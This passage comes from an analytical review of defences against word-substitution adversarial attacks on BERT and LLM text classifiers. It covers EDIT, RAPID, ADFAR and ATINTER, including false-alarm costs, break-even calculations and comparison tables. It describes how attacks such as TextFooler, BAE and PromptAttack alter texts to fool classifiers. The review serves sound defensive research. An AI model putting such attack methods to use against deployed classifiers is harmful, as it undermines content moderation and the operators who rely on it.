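Sabir and colleagues conclude that EDIT preserves the meaning but sometimes produces awkward sentences. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Ratings of 3 to 4 leave room for noticeable changes, and ten checks can't establish how reliable GPT-4o's ratings are. They also report no scores for the adversarial texts before conversion. Those texts share most of their words with the originals, so much of the measured similarity may come from words that neither the attacker nor EDIT changed.

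A sentence-level score can also be high when the meaning has changed seriously. In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) tested BAE with a required sentence similarity of at least 0.936. People who saw its replacements in context rated whether they preserved the meaning, and the average was only 1.85 on a scale from 1 to 7. BAE uses a different similarity model than Sabir and colleagues did, so the similarity scores are not directly comparable. But both models represent a whole text at once, and changing one word may barely affect that representation.

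EDIT's similarity scores don't appear to bring its output closer to the original text. On 160 adversarial texts, token-level similarity was 0.604 when replacements were chosen by word similarity alone and 0.611 when they were chosen only by the fall in the classifier's confidence. Sentence-level similarity was between 0.846 and 0.855 under every scoring rule. This is likely because EDIT can compare candidates only with the flagged text. If an attack changed "reversed" to "quashed", for example, the nearest synonym of "quashed" might not be close to "reversed".

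For ExplainableGuard, Guan and colleagues measured BLEU, which counts the words and word pairs that the cleaned text shares with the original. The scores were 0.81 to 0.89 on three sets of short texts and 0.62 on IMDB. They exclude every text that the classifier still got wrong after cleaning. BLEU also measures wording, not meaning. Swapping "hate" for "love", as the system did in one review, changes one word in about 120 and hardly affects the score. The two human raters judged the explanations, not whether the cleaned text preserved the meaning.

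### When the rewriter judges the sentiment

Some of ExplainableGuard's published repairs do not affect any opinion. DeepSeek-Reasoner corrected "gurl" to "girl" and, in a question about New Year's resolutions, "gaol" to "goal". Other repairs change the opinion expressed. In a sentence praising the director Sam Mendes, the model deleted the final word, "unfortunately". Its stated reason was that the word "artificially injected negativity into an otherwise positive statement". This repair depended on first classifying the statement as positive, which is the classifier's job.

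The model may be able to look for incoherence without classifying the sentiment, and the review containing "hate" offers some support for this. The reviewer complains about the ending and then writes, "But, except for that, I hate the movie." After a complaint, "except for that" leads a reader to expect praise, so "hate" looks wrong even to someone who has not been asked for a label. Still, the model can't notice that two opinions clash without recognising both. The Mendes sentence contains less evidence, since one word disagrees with the rest. Genuine reviews can also contain such clashes, because reviewers write sarcastic remarks and mixed verdicts.

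Like LLAMOS, this raises the question of whether the operator should simply ask the model for the label. *From Insight to Exploit* (2025) notes that large language models can classify text accurately from instructions alone, without task-specific training. Direct classification would also avoid distorting the text. Guan and colleagues compared their system only with an undefended GPT-3.5, so their results don't show how well DeepSeek-Reasoner would have labelled the same texts by itself.

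The experiments with LLAMOS come closer to such a test, because GPT-3.5 was the classifier and Lin and colleagues used no stronger model for the rewriting. GPT-3.5 correctly labelled 43.0% of attacked SST-2 sentences without rewriting and a reported average of 82.5% with it. This suggests that rewriting can help even a model that can classify the text itself.

However, the comparison favours rewriting in two ways. First, the attack created its texts to fool GPT-3.5 as a direct classifier. Second, the 43.0% matches the success rate of the full attack, which picks the most damaging of several altered versions, while the 82.5% is an average over nine kinds of alteration. Against the most damaging of the nine, accuracy with rewriting was 74.5%. A fairer test would use texts that fool BERT and compare GPT-3.5's own labels with the labels BERT gives after GPT-3.5 has rewritten the texts.

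Even if direct classification did better in that test, some operators would have reasons to keep a separate classifier. A company may use its own categories, which are hard to describe in a prompt but which a classifier has learned from thousands of past decisions. Large language models are also open to attack when they classify text directly, and *From Insight to Exploit* develops such an attack. The results of Jiang and colleagues also show that not every rewriter needs to judge the label. The objection applies mainly to systems that receive a description of the task or treat a word's sentiment as evidence of an attack.

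### Attacks that change the meaning for people

These defences try to restore the original text's label, assuming that the attack left the meaning intact. PromptAttack, which produced ExplainableGuard's test texts, uses an automatic filter to enforce this. *An LLM can Fool Itself* (2023), the paper that introduced the attack, describes a filter that checks the share of changed words and the similarity between the original and altered texts. A text can pass both checks even if one inserted word reverses its meaning.

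In an example from Lin and colleagues, the attack inserted "not" into "it's a charming and often affecting journey" and added a random user name at the end. LLAMOS removed the user name but left "not" in place, and GPT-3.5 labelled the sentence negative. Lin and colleagues count this as a failed defence because the original was positive, though they acknowledge that nothing distinguishes the altered sentence from a natural one. Most people would also call the altered sentence negative, so a defence can succeed on this example only by returning a label that the text no longer supports.

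Morris and colleagues asked people to rate whether an attack's changes preserved the meaning of a text, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). TextFooler averaged 3.28 and a genetic attack 2.70, both below the minimum of 4 that the researchers propose. In one film review, TextFooler turned "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier then labelled the review negative, which is arguably correct for the altered text.

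In a larger study, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023) asked 378 people to label short reviews, some of them altered by one of nine attacks. Participants gave the original label to 88.8% of the unaltered texts but only 71.9% of the adversarial ones. The table shows four of the attacks, with a separate rating from 1 to 4 for how well each preserved the meaning.

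| Attack | Original label given (%) | Meaning preserved (1–4) |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85.9 | 2.47 |
| PWWS | 74.8 | 2.09 |
| BERT-Attack | 71.1 | 2.07 |
| BAE | 55.4 | 1.70 |

With only two possible labels, people did little better than chance at recovering the original label of BAE texts. EDIT restores the original label for a median of 85% of the BAE texts it flags. The two studies used different texts, so their results aren't exactly comparable. But if a defence restores the original label far more often than people do, some of the labels it restores are probably wrong for the text as altered by the attack.

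Such texts may also be less dangerous than they look. Dyrmishi and colleagues point out that an attacker usually wants a message to reach human readers with its meaning intact. An abusive message that gets past the classifier still fails if readers no longer recognize it as abuse.

Hauser and colleagues reach a much harsher verdict, estimating that between 96% and 99% of successful attacks do not preserve the meaning. They had people rate individual word replacements and counted an attack as valid only if every replacement in it was valid:

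P(valid attack) = Σ p(i) × qⁱ

Here p(i) is the share of attacks that change i words, and q is the share of replacements that people accept. For TextFooler, q was 0.24 when people saw the words in context. An attack therefore has a 24% chance of being valid if it changes one word, about 6% if it changes two, and about 1% if it changes three. Weighting these chances by p(i) gives an average of about 4% across all TextFooler's attacks.

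This standard is very strict, because one poor synonym disqualifies a whole review even if the writer's opinion remains obvious. The calculation also treats the replacements as independent. It is therefore compatible with the finding by Dyrmishi and colleagues that people still give 85.9% of TextFooler texts their original label. Much less of the meaning has to survive for a text to keep a label such as "positive" than for it to be a faithful copy.

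In other human checks, altered texts kept their original label more often. *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021) reports that up to 93% of TextFooler's texts kept their original sentiment. *SemAttack* (2022), which introduces a different attack, reports that people labelled 93.9% of its altered Yelp reviews correctly, about two points fewer than for clean reviews, though it tested only 50 of each. The original label is therefore a reasonable target for some attacks but doubtful for others, especially BAE.

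### Stricter limits on the attacker

Researchers can reduce this problem by allowing only changes that people accept. To create adjusted TextFooler, Morris and colleagues raised the minimum similarity between a word and its replacement from 0.5 to 0.9, required a sentence similarity of at least 0.98, and added a grammar checker. The next table compares the ordinary and adjusted attacks against BERT.

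| Dataset | Meaning preserved (1–5), ordinary | Adjusted | Attack success (%), ordinary | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 3.41 | 4.06 | 85.0 | 13.9 |
| Yelp | 3.05 | 3.94 | 93.2 | 5.3 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 3.37 | 4.18 | 86.6 | 10.6 |

People now agreed, on average, that the changes preserved the meaning, but the attack rarely succeeded. The limit on word similarity caused most of the drop in success rate. When Morris and colleagues removed that limit and kept the others, the rate returned to 87.1% on IMDB and 74.6% on Yelp. Much of TextFooler's success therefore comes from replacements that are not close synonyms.

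Hauser and colleagues consider these limits too strict. Morris and colleagues set them at the level where the average rating reaches "agree", which also excludes many less similar replacements that people would accept. A classifier's real vulnerability to meaning-preserving attacks probably lies between the two sets of success rates.

The adjusted attack is better for testing defences because the original label is usually still correct. EDIT's results on it are encouraging. Its median overall accuracy is above 91%, although wrong answers count as correct if EDIT alerted an analyst. There is little evidence for short texts, because such a strict attack rarely succeeds on them.

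## What happens to clean text that is flagged by mistake?

A false alarm causes harm only when the defence transforms a clean text that the classifier had labelled correctly and the new version gets a different label. The total harm depends on how often this happens and on how much of the incoming text is adversarial.

Texts that the detector lets through keep the classifier's label, and flagged texts get the label of their converted version. For clean text, this gives

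clean accuracy = (1 − FPR) × A_unflagged + FPR × T_clean

FPR is the false positive rate, A_unflagged is the classifier's accuracy on the clean texts that the detector lets through, and T_clean is the transformation accuracy on the clean texts that it flags. Without the defence, the classifier would have labelled the flagged texts itself, with some accuracy A_flagged. The defence therefore costs

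loss of clean accuracy = FPR × (A_flagged − T_clean)

An operator can reduce this loss by flagging fewer clean texts or by using a conversion that leaves more of their labels intact.

The formula for adversarial text is simpler if every such text has already fooled the classifier. The texts that the detector misses keep their wrong labels, so

recovery = D × T_adv

where D is the detection rate and T_adv is the transformation accuracy on adversarial text.

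Lowering the detection threshold raises both D and FPR. The defence recovers more adversarial texts, but clean accuracy falls if conversion does worse than the classifier on the newly flagged clean texts. Mozes and colleagues measured how detection changes with the false positive rate for FGWS, their detector based on rare words. At a false positive rate of around 10%, it caught 76% to 92% of adversarial IMDB reviews, depending on the attack. At the stricter settings of 1% and 5%, it caught 33.6% to 90.0%. On SST-2, the range fell from 57–75% to 32–67%.

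### A worked example

Results for EDIT show how large the effect can be. BERT labels 95.3% of clean IMDB reviews correctly. EDIT's detector wrongly flags 13% of them and catches 94.5% of adversarial ones. Its transformation accuracy is 69.2% on flagged clean text and 88.6% on adversarial text. Then

clean accuracy = 0.87 × 95.3% + 0.13 × 69.2% = 91.9%

recovery = 0.945 × 88.6% = 83.7%

This calculation is only an illustration, because it combines inputs from different tables in the work of Sabir and colleagues and assumes that the classifier is as accurate on flagged clean texts as on the others. The first three inputs are for BERT on IMDB, while the two transformation accuracies summarise several datasets.

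If 100 of 10,000 incoming texts (1%) are adversarial, the detector flags about 95 of them along with 1,287 of the 9,900 clean texts, so only about 7% of its flags are right. Conversion then restores the correct label for 84 adversarial texts but causes 336 clean texts to lose theirs, which leaves about 250 more wrong labels than without the defence.

The defence breaks even when gains and losses are equal. If p is the share of incoming texts that are adversarial, this happens when

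p × D × T_adv = (1 − p) × FPR × (A_flagged − T_clean)

With the figures above, p is 3.9%, so the defence raises total accuracy only if more than about 4% of the traffic is adversarial. At the break-even point, 23% of flagged texts are adversarial. This percentage depends only on how conversion affects clean and adversarial text, so converting a single text is likewise worthwhile only if it has at least a 23% chance of being adversarial.

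The best threshold therefore depends on how much of the traffic is adversarial. In the next table, the last row uses the EDIT figures, and the two rows above it use invented detection rates. Transformation accuracy is the same in every row. All figures are percentages, and the last three columns give total accuracy for different shares of adversarial text.

| Setting | FPR | Detection | Clean accuracy | Recovery | 1% adversarial | 10% adversarial | 50% adversarial |
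|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | – | 95.3 | 0 | 94.3 | 85.8 | 47.7 |
| Strict | 1 | 50 | 95.0 | 44.3 | 94.5 | 90.0 | 69.7 |
| Medium | 5 | 80 | 94.0 | 70.9 | 93.8 | 91.7 | 82.4 |
| EDIT | 13 | 94.5 | 91.9 | 83.7 | 91.8 | 91.1 | 87.8 |

When half of the texts are adversarial, as in most tests of detectors, the most sensitive setting gives by far the best result. When only 1% are adversarial, a detector that misses half of the attacks does best, but it improves total accuracy by only 0.2 points.

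Total accuracy counts all mistakes equally, though few operators would consider them equally bad. When 1% of texts are adversarial, the EDIT setting causes four clean texts to lose their correct labels for each adversarial text it recovers. That may be worthwhile for a company filtering fraudulent mail but not for one counting favourable reviews.

### Why conversion damages correct labels

EDIT's search succeeds only if the label changes, which suits adversarial text. But if a clean text flagged by mistake already has its true label, any change makes the label wrong, so the text keeps the correct label only if the search fails.

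Suppose a reviewer writes "A droll, unhurried film", the classifier labels it positive, and the detector flags it because two of the words are rare. Replacing "droll" with "odd" lowers the classifier's confidence in the positive label, and replacing "unhurried" with "slow" lowers it further. The classifier labels the result, "An odd, slow film", negative, and the detector doesn't flag it because it contains no rare words, so the system records a successful conversion.

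EDIT isn't the only defence with this problem. *The Best Defense is Attack* (Yang and Li, 2023) describes RAPID, a system that explicitly uses an attack to repair text. When its detector flags a text, RAPID runs PWWS against the label the classifier has just given. It produces three altered versions, compares their representations inside the classifier, and uses the label of the version most similar to the other two. In the paper's example, an attacker has replaced "exploration" with "investigation". RAPID leaves that word alone and puts "interesting" elsewhere in the sentence, which restores the label.

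Yang and Li explain that an adversarial attack can repair a text "provided that we know its fake labels". A clean text's label is usually correct, so a successful attack makes it wrong. RAPID limits this damage by flagging few clean texts. Yang and Li report a false positive rate of about 2% and a very slight loss of accuracy on clean text. Even if conversion ruined every clean text that was flagged, that accuracy would fall by only about 2 points.

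Failed attacks pose a related problem, because their labels are still correct and the recovery formula doesn't cover them. Yang and Li include failed attacks when they train their detector, which teaches it to flag altered text whether or not the classifier was fooled. Conversion could then replace a correct label with a wrong one. For instance, if a classifier correctly labels a reworded insult as abusive, a search for a different label might change the text so that the classifier labels it acceptable.

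### Two versions of the same result

Sabir and colleagues tested EDIT's conversion on both clean and adversarial texts, but they interpreted the results differently in the two versions of their paper. In the first version, the median transformation accuracy for wrongly flagged clean texts was 45.25%. They called this low value "highly desirable" and took it to mean that the system had avoided unnecessary label changes.

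That interpretation makes sense only if 45.25% is the share of texts whose label changed. By the definition of transformation accuracy, however, it should be the share that ended with their true label. Both readings are bad for the defence, because conversion either changed nearly half of the flagged clean texts' labels, most of which were presumably correct before, or left 54.75% of the texts with wrong labels.

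The revised version gives 69.23% and treats it as the share of texts that kept their true label, so a higher value is now better. The worked example uses this more favourable number. If only 45.25% of flagged clean texts got their true label, clean accuracy would be 88.8% instead of 91.9%, and 7.2% of the traffic would have to be adversarial for the defence to break even.

### What happened to 1,000 clean texts

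The earlier test of 500 clean film reviews and 500 clean news items also recorded the final label EDIT gave each one. The last column below comes from the first version of the paper and a different sample.

| Dataset | Clean texts flagged (%) | Alerts (%) | Accuracy with EDIT (%) | Accuracy of BERT alone (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 10.2 | 0.2 | 91.2 | 95.3 |
| AG News | 4.0 | 0.4 | 96.0 | 96.5 |

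The IMDB result is close to the worked example. With 10.2% of texts flagged, the formula predicts a clean accuracy of 92.6%. The measured accuracy was 91.2%, and the 1.4-point difference could easily be due to chance in a sample of 500. On AG News, the apparent loss is only half a point, or two or three news items, which is too small to distinguish from no loss.

The test also included 500 TextFooler texts from each dataset. If all of them had fooled the classifier without the defence, the defence would correct as many errors as it caused when about 4% of the text was adversarial on IMDB and 0.6% on AG News. An operator can't assume that false alarms will do the same amount of harm on different kinds of text.

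The IMDB results for adversarial text show that the assumption can fail. The detector flagged 82.4% of these 500 reviews, but 95.4% of the 500 received their true label, so at least 65 were labelled correctly without being flagged. Some of these may never have fooled the classifier. EDIT also runs a spelling corrector on texts that the detector does not flag, which may have restored the correct labels of others.

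The alerts on clean text are harder to explain. Sabir and colleagues state that EDIT alerts an analyst if a flagged text keeps its label after every replacement attempt. In this test, EDIT flagged 51 clean IMDB reviews and raised one alert, so by that rule it must have changed the labels of the other 50. At its usual accuracy, BERT alone would have made about 23 mistakes on 500 reviews, but with EDIT there were 44. For 50 label changes to produce that increase, EDIT must have changed about 35 correct labels to wrong ones and corrected about 15 of BERT's mistakes.

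By that account, only about 16 of the 51 flagged reviews (31%) ended with their true label, compared with 69% in the revised paper. The published rule may not match the code exactly, and the spelling corrector may have affected some labels. But if the rule is accurate, the detector flagged most of the reviews that BERT had misclassified, which is plausible because a clean text that confuses the classifier may look much like an adversarial one. A_flagged would then be well below 95.3%, so the defence would sometimes help a clean text by accident.

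### When an alert counts as a correct answer

Sabir and colleagues report two kinds of overall accuracy. One counts the texts that end with their true label. The other also counts a text with a wrong label if EDIT has alerted an analyst:

overall accuracy = (true labels + wrong labels with an alert) / all texts

Including alerts raises the score from about 84% to about 89%. Of every 100 texts, about 84 get the right label, 5 get a wrong label and an alert, and 11 get a wrong label and no alert. Crediting the system for the five is reasonable if an analyst soon reads and corrects them, but the formula doesn't include the analyst's time. Unnecessary alerts don't lower the score either, so a system that raised an alert for every text would reach 100%.

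A separate measure, alert accuracy, penalises unnecessary alerts. It counts a flagged text as a success if the label is right and there is no alert, or if the label is wrong and there is one. It covers only flagged texts, so attacks that the detector misses don't affect it.

When EDIT flags a clean text that the classifier labelled correctly, it raises an alert if the search fails and the text keeps its true label, but not if the search succeeds and the label becomes wrong. In the test on 500 clean texts from each dataset, EDIT left 44 wrong labels on IMDB and 20 on AG News, but raised only one alert on IMDB and two on AG News. Sabir and colleagues write that the false detections were "internally resolved without escalation", but there would be just as few alerts if the system had changed correct labels to wrong ones.

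The first version of the paper points to the same weakness. It measured how well EDIT recognised cases that needed a human. The medians were between 54% and 93% for the different attacks, but only 24.5% for clean text. Sabir and colleagues again took the low figure as a good sign, because it meant fewer interruptions for the analyst.

The small number of alerts also depends on running the full conversion. Suppose EDIT only detected adversarial text and sent alerts. With the figures from the worked example and 1% adversarial text, an analyst would receive about 1,380 of every 10,000 texts, and about 1,290 of them would be clean. At EDIT's average of 6.94 seconds per text, converting the flagged texts would take about two and a half hours of computing for the clean ones and 11 minutes for the adversarial ones.

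### Converting flagged texts or every text

Only the texts that a detector flags are converted. The clearest test of the detector's value is in *Defending Pre-trained Language Models from Adversarial Word Substitution Without Performance Sacrifice* (Bao, Wang and Zhao, 2021). They argue that an operator who doesn't know whether the system is under attack needs to maintain accuracy on ordinary text. Yang and Li add that converting every input wastes computing time.

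The system of Bao and colleagues is called ADFAR, short for Anomaly Detection with Frequency-Aware Randomization. The detector is a second output on the same BERT model that classifies the text, so one run of the model returns both a label and a judgement on whether the text is adversarial. If the detector flags the text, ADFAR converts it in three steps:

1. It selects 30% of the words, starting with those that are rare in a general frequency dictionary and adding others at random.
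2. For each selected word, it finds the 20 closest synonyms in a word embedding and keeps the 10 most common.
3. It replaces the word with one of these at random.

When clean text is flagged by mistake, the model classifies a transformed version of it. The transformation often makes the wording worse, as in "a small essence of a film that challenge ranking". To help the model handle such text, Bao and colleagues train it on adversarial texts from TextFooler and on randomised copies of all its training texts. They train the detector only on the texts that haven't been randomised.

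They also tested a version that has no detector and randomises every input. The next table gives percentage accuracy on clean text and under a TextFooler attack. Both defended versions include adversarial training.

| Version | Rotten Tomatoes, clean | Rotten Tomatoes, attacked | SST-2, clean | SST-2, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT alone | 86.2 | 16.9 | 93.1 | 39.8 |
| Every text randomised | 85.0 | 72.8 | 90.6 | 82.6 |
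| Only flagged texts randomised | 86.6 | 66.0 | 92.3 | 73.8 |

The detector raises accuracy on clean text by 1.6 to 1.7 points but lowers accuracy under attack by 7 to 9 points, because attacked sentences that it misses go through unchanged. Using the detector gives higher total accuracy as long as less than about 19% of the text is attacked on Rotten Tomatoes, or 16% on SST-2. Most operators would probably see a much smaller share of attacked text than that.

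False alarms reduce ADFAR's accuracy very little. Its precision and recall on 500 clean and 500 adversarial sentences imply a false positive rate of about 9% on Rotten Tomatoes and 12% on SST-2, similar to EDIT's. But randomising every clean sentence lowers accuracy by only about 2 points, so randomising 12% of them should lower it by about a quarter of a point. In the worked example, EDIT's conversion lowers accuracy on flagged clean text by 26 points, because EDIT searches for words that change the label, while ADFAR replaces words without using the label. If EDIT converted every input, its clean accuracy would be around 69%, too low to be useful.

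Detectors that judge each word separately can raise many more false alarms. Bao and colleagues also tested DISP, counting a sentence as flagged if DISP suspected at least one word. Its precision of 68% and recall of 92% on Rotten Tomatoes imply that it flagged about 43% of clean sentences, and the full DISP system lowered clean accuracy there from 86.2% to 82.0%. (Its published precision of 39.5% on SST-2 must be a misprint, as it would require more false alarms than there were clean sentences.)

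Gupta and colleagues later compared ADFAR with SAFER and their own rewriter, ATINTER, which runs on every input. SAFER makes many copies of each input with random synonyms and averages the results. The table shows the change in clean accuracy, in percentage points, compared with the undefended BERT in the same paper.

| Dataset | ADFAR, tested by Bao and colleagues | ADFAR, tested by Gupta and colleagues | ATINTER | SAFER |
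|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | −0.7 | −2.5 | −0.4 | −3.1 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | +0.4 | −1.8 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| MNLI | −1.4 | −5.4 | −0.5 | −5.5 |
| AG News | not tested | −2.5 | −0.2 | −3.7 |

ADFAR loses some clean accuracy, despite its paper's title, and in the later tests it loses more than ATINTER, a rewriter with no detector. False alarms probably explain only part of this loss, since ADFAR also retrains the classifier, and a detector can't prevent losses from retraining. ATINTER does well because it has learned to copy clean text, so its T_clean is close to the classifier's normal accuracy and a detector could improve it only slightly.

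Converting every text lowers accuracy when it removes information the classifier needs. SampleShielder, another defence in the same comparison, classifies random samples of the text and combines the results. It lowered clean accuracy by 4 points on AG News, but from 83.5% to 41.4% on MNLI, where the classifier has to compare two sentences. Conversion also takes time: ATINTER took 95 milliseconds per text, compared with 22 for a defence that only retrains the classifier. ADFAR took 18 milliseconds on different hardware, just 15% longer than BERT alone, because most texts go through the model only once.

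A gate helps only if the detector flags different texts from those that conversion would damage. FGWS tends to flag the same ones, because it flags a text when replacing its rare words sharply lowers confidence in the current label. If the replacement turns a confident correct label into a wrong one, confidence must fall sharply, so FGWS will almost certainly flag the text. Converting only flagged texts would therefore lower clean accuracy nearly as much as converting them all. When Mozes and colleagues replaced the rare words in every clean text, accuracy changed by between −0.2 and +1.0 points on IMDB, depending on the classifier, and fell by 1.8 to 2.9 points on SST-2. RS&V has the same problem, because it flags a text only when its vote produces a different label. If the system adopts the result of the vote, every false alarm on a correctly labelled text becomes a mistake.

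### Which clean texts a detector flags

A false positive rate is an average, and the risk probably varies between writers. The papers on EDIT, FGWS and RAPID give rates for whole datasets and don't break them down by dialect, typing errors or the writer's first language. Still, the signals these systems use suggest which texts are most at risk.

FGWS looks for rare words, which include many of an attacker's synonyms but also surnames, technical terms, regional vocabulary and most typing errors. It raises a false alarm only if replacing such a word with a more common one lowers the classifier's confidence, so a film reviewer's unusual adjective is more at risk than an unfamiliar place name. EDIT's detector uses word frequency too, and its locator checks for grammatical errors. Yang and Li credit their detector's success on unfamiliar attacks to its sensitivity to grammatical errors and misused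 words, which also occur in language learners' writing.

EDIT can alter even clean texts that its detector doesn't flag. Its spelling corrector looks for words that don't appear in the classifier's training data and replaces them with similar known words. In the first version of the paper, Sabir and colleagues give the example of "Hell0", written with a zero. The corrector could also replace a dialect word or an unusual name with a different word.

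The standard tests can hardly reveal such effects, because their clean texts come from the same collections as the classifier's training data and so have a familiar vocabulary and style. Yang and Li found that RAPID detected attacks less well on AG News, and they suggest this is because BERT's original training data contained no news. Their explanation concerns missed attacks, but unfamiliar text could just as well cause false alarms.

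Average accuracy on clean text can hide a large difference between groups. Suppose EDIT flagged 13% of all clean texts but 40% of those by second-language writers, and the other figures from the worked example stayed the same. Clean accuracy would be 91.9% overall but 84.9% for second-language writers.

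## How do these defences compare with adversarial training?

Because adversarial training changes only the classifier, it can't raise a false alarm or garble a clean text, though retraining may itself lower clean accuracy. Researchers usually describe it as an attack nested inside a training run:

min_θ E_(x, y) [ max_(x′ ∈ S(x)) L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Here θ stands for the classifier's parameters, E for the average over the training texts, and S(x) for the altered versions of a text x that an attacker may use. L is the loss, which rises as the classifier's confidence in the true label y falls. The inner maximum finds the version of each text with the highest loss, and the outer minimum adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss on those versions.

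### Why the inner search is hard for text

In an image, a program can approach the inner maximum by changing every pixel slightly in the direction that raises the loss. This doesn't work for text, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "funny" to "laughable". Trying every combination of synonyms is also impossible. *Bridging Robustness and Generalization Against Word Substitution Attacks in NLP* (Bouri and Saoud, 2025) allows up to eight neighbours per word in some experiments. A 16-word sentence with eight neighbours for every word would have 9¹⁶ versions, or nearly two quadrillion.

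Attacks such as TextFooler find a damaging version of a sentence without trying every possible version, but they are still slow. In tests by Gupta and colleagues, TextFooler needed an average of 95 classifier queries per SST-2 sentence, so a single pass over the roughly 67,000 training sentences would take about 6.4 million queries. Strictly, the attack should also start again whenever the parameters change, because the updated classifier has different weak points.

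The simplest shortcut to adversarial training is to run an attack once, add its outputs to the training data with the original texts' labels, and train as usual. Alzantot and colleagues tried this in 2018, and Gupta and colleagues cite their work as evidence that it helps little. This shortcut is data augmentation, because it doesn't generate new adversarial texts as the classifier changes.

A second approach makes the attack fast enough to repeat during training. A2T, short for Attack to Training, uses gradients to find the important words, whereas TextFooler finds them by deleting each word in turn and querying the classifier again. A2T then replaces those words with neighbours in a word embedding, subject to checks on part of speech and sentence similarity. Bouri and Saoud note that even the faster attacks make training much slower than normal.

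Other methods avoid choosing words at all. They add a small perturbation δ to the embeddings v of the text, where gradients work as they do for pixels:

max_(‖δ‖ ≤ ε) L(f_θ(v + δ), y)

PGD, short for projected gradient descent, takes several steps uphill on the loss, brings δ back within the limit ε after each one, and trains on the result. FreeLB works similarly but also uses the gradients from the intermediate steps to update the parameters. The perturbed point usually doesn't correspond to any real word. ASCC and DNE keep closer to real substitutions by restricting each word to the convex hull of its synonyms, which means that its embedding can only be a weighted average of theirs:

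v′ = Σ a_j v_j, with a_j ≥ 0 and Σ a_j = 1

### ATINTER against retrained classifiers

Gupta and colleagues compared ATINTER, their rewriter, with the simplest kind of adversarial training. They also tested SHIELD, which replaces the last layer of BERT with a randomised ensemble of small expert networks, and ADFAR, which retrains the classifier and also alters flagged inputs. All attacks were live, with no limit on queries. The table gives clean accuracy and then the percentage of attacks that failed.

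| Dataset, defence | Clean | TextFooler | TextBugger | BAE | PWWS | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, none | 92.4 | 4.8 | 31.3 | 33.9 | 13.4 | 18.6 |
| SST-2, adversarial training | 88.4 | 5.7 | 23.1 | 34.6 | 13.2 | 10.1 |
| SST-2, SHIELD | 88.8 | 6.6 | 25.1 | 28.5 | 13.6 | 9.7 |
| SST-2, ADFAR | 89.9 | 19.5 | 29.3 | 37.1 | 20.9 | 22.8 |
| SST-2, ATINTER | 92.0 | 24.0 | 40.5 | 34.2 | 22.9 | 25.3 |
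| AG News, none | 94.9 | 18.2 | 47.7 | 84.8 | 43.2 | 38.9 |
| AG News, adversarial training | 94.1 | 19.1 | 49.1 | 83.4 | 44.1 | 39.7 |
| AG News, SHIELD | 92.4 | 20.1 | 51.7 | 81.8 | 44.9 | 39.7 |
| AG News, ADFAR | 92.4 | 58.3 | 52.5 | 79.7 | 45.9 | 47.1 |
| AG News, ATINTER | 94.7 | 73.0 | 63.9 | 87.3 | 63.9 | 49.7 |

On SST-2, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by four points and improved robustness to TextFooler by less than one point. It also made the classifier easier to fool with misspellings, as the share of DeepWordBug attacks that failed fell from 18.6% to 10.1%. On AG News, the ATINTER rewriter increased the number of queries an attack needed by more than adversarial training did. TextFooler averaged 334 queries per text against the undefended classifier, 379 after adversarial training and 520 with ATINTER.

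Other defences outperform ATINTER in some comparisons. Against BAE on SST-2, adversarial training is ahead of it by 0.4 points, or a few sentences, and ADFAR by almost three points. Against BAE on MNLI, the sentence-pair task, adversarial training (20.7%) and SHIELD (20.9%) score slightly higher than ATINTER (20.4%). ADFAR and ATINTER are within 0.1 points of each other on MNLI against PWWS and DeepWordBug.

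The next table averages the results for the five attacks. It gives the change in the share of failed attacks, in percentage points, calculated from the individual results.

| Defence | SST-2 | Rotten Tomatoes | MNLI | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | −3.1 | −1.7 | +1.8 | +0.5 |
| SHIELD | −3.7 | −5.7 | +2.1 | +1.1 |
| ADFAR | +5.5 | −1.4 | +4.7 | +10.1 |
| ATINTER | +9.0 | +7.4 | +7.1 | +21.0 |

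(The summary in the paper differs slightly. It lists a loss of 1.0 point for adversarial training on AG News, where the individual results give a small gain.)

The baselines may be weaker than they could have been. SHIELD has a setting, τ, that trades clean accuracy against robustness, and Gupta and colleagues chose the value that kept the most clean accuracy, so their results probably understate how much it can protect a classifier. They also had to adapt ADFAR's code for AG News and MNLI. Bao and colleagues, who designed ADFAR, reported 73.8% accuracy for it on SST-2 under TextFooler, but their undefended classifier reached 39.8% under the same attack, so they must have run a much milder version. Most importantly, the adversarial training in the table is plain augmentation, which Alzantot and colleagues had tried five years earlier.

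### Stronger training on the same kind of text

*Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) tested several of the embedding-space methods under one set-up, again with BERT and live attacks. It included no rewriting defence, so comparing these methods with ATINTER requires combining results from two papers. The undefended classifiers in the two papers were about equally fragile, as TextFooler failed on 6.9% of SST-2 sentences in this paper and 4.8% in that of Gupta and colleagues. Measuring each defence against the undefended classifier in its own paper removes most of this difference.

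The table shows the resulting changes on SST-2 in percentage points. The attack columns show changes in the share of attacks that failed. TAVAT is another method that perturbs embeddings during training.

| Defence | Tested by | Clean accuracy | TextFooler | TextBugger | PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation | Gupta and colleagues | −4.0 | +0.9 | −8.2 | −0.2 |
| ATINTER, 220 million parameters | Gupta and colleagues | −0.4 | +19.2 | +9.2 | +9.5 |
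| ATINTER, 3 billion parameters | Gupta and colleagues | −0.3 | +34.5 | +26.2 | +21.7 |
| PGD | Wang and colleagues | −0.9 | +7.0 | +7.1 | +9.5 |
| FreeLB | Wang and colleagues | +0.1 | +4.8 | +6.8 | +7.7 |
| TAVAT | Wang and colleagues | −1.6 | +6.6 | +7.0 | +11.6 |
| DNE | Wang and colleagues | −5.4 | +5.8 | −5.2 | +7.8 |
| PURE | Wang and colleagues | −1.2 | +26.6 | +18.9 | +24.7 |

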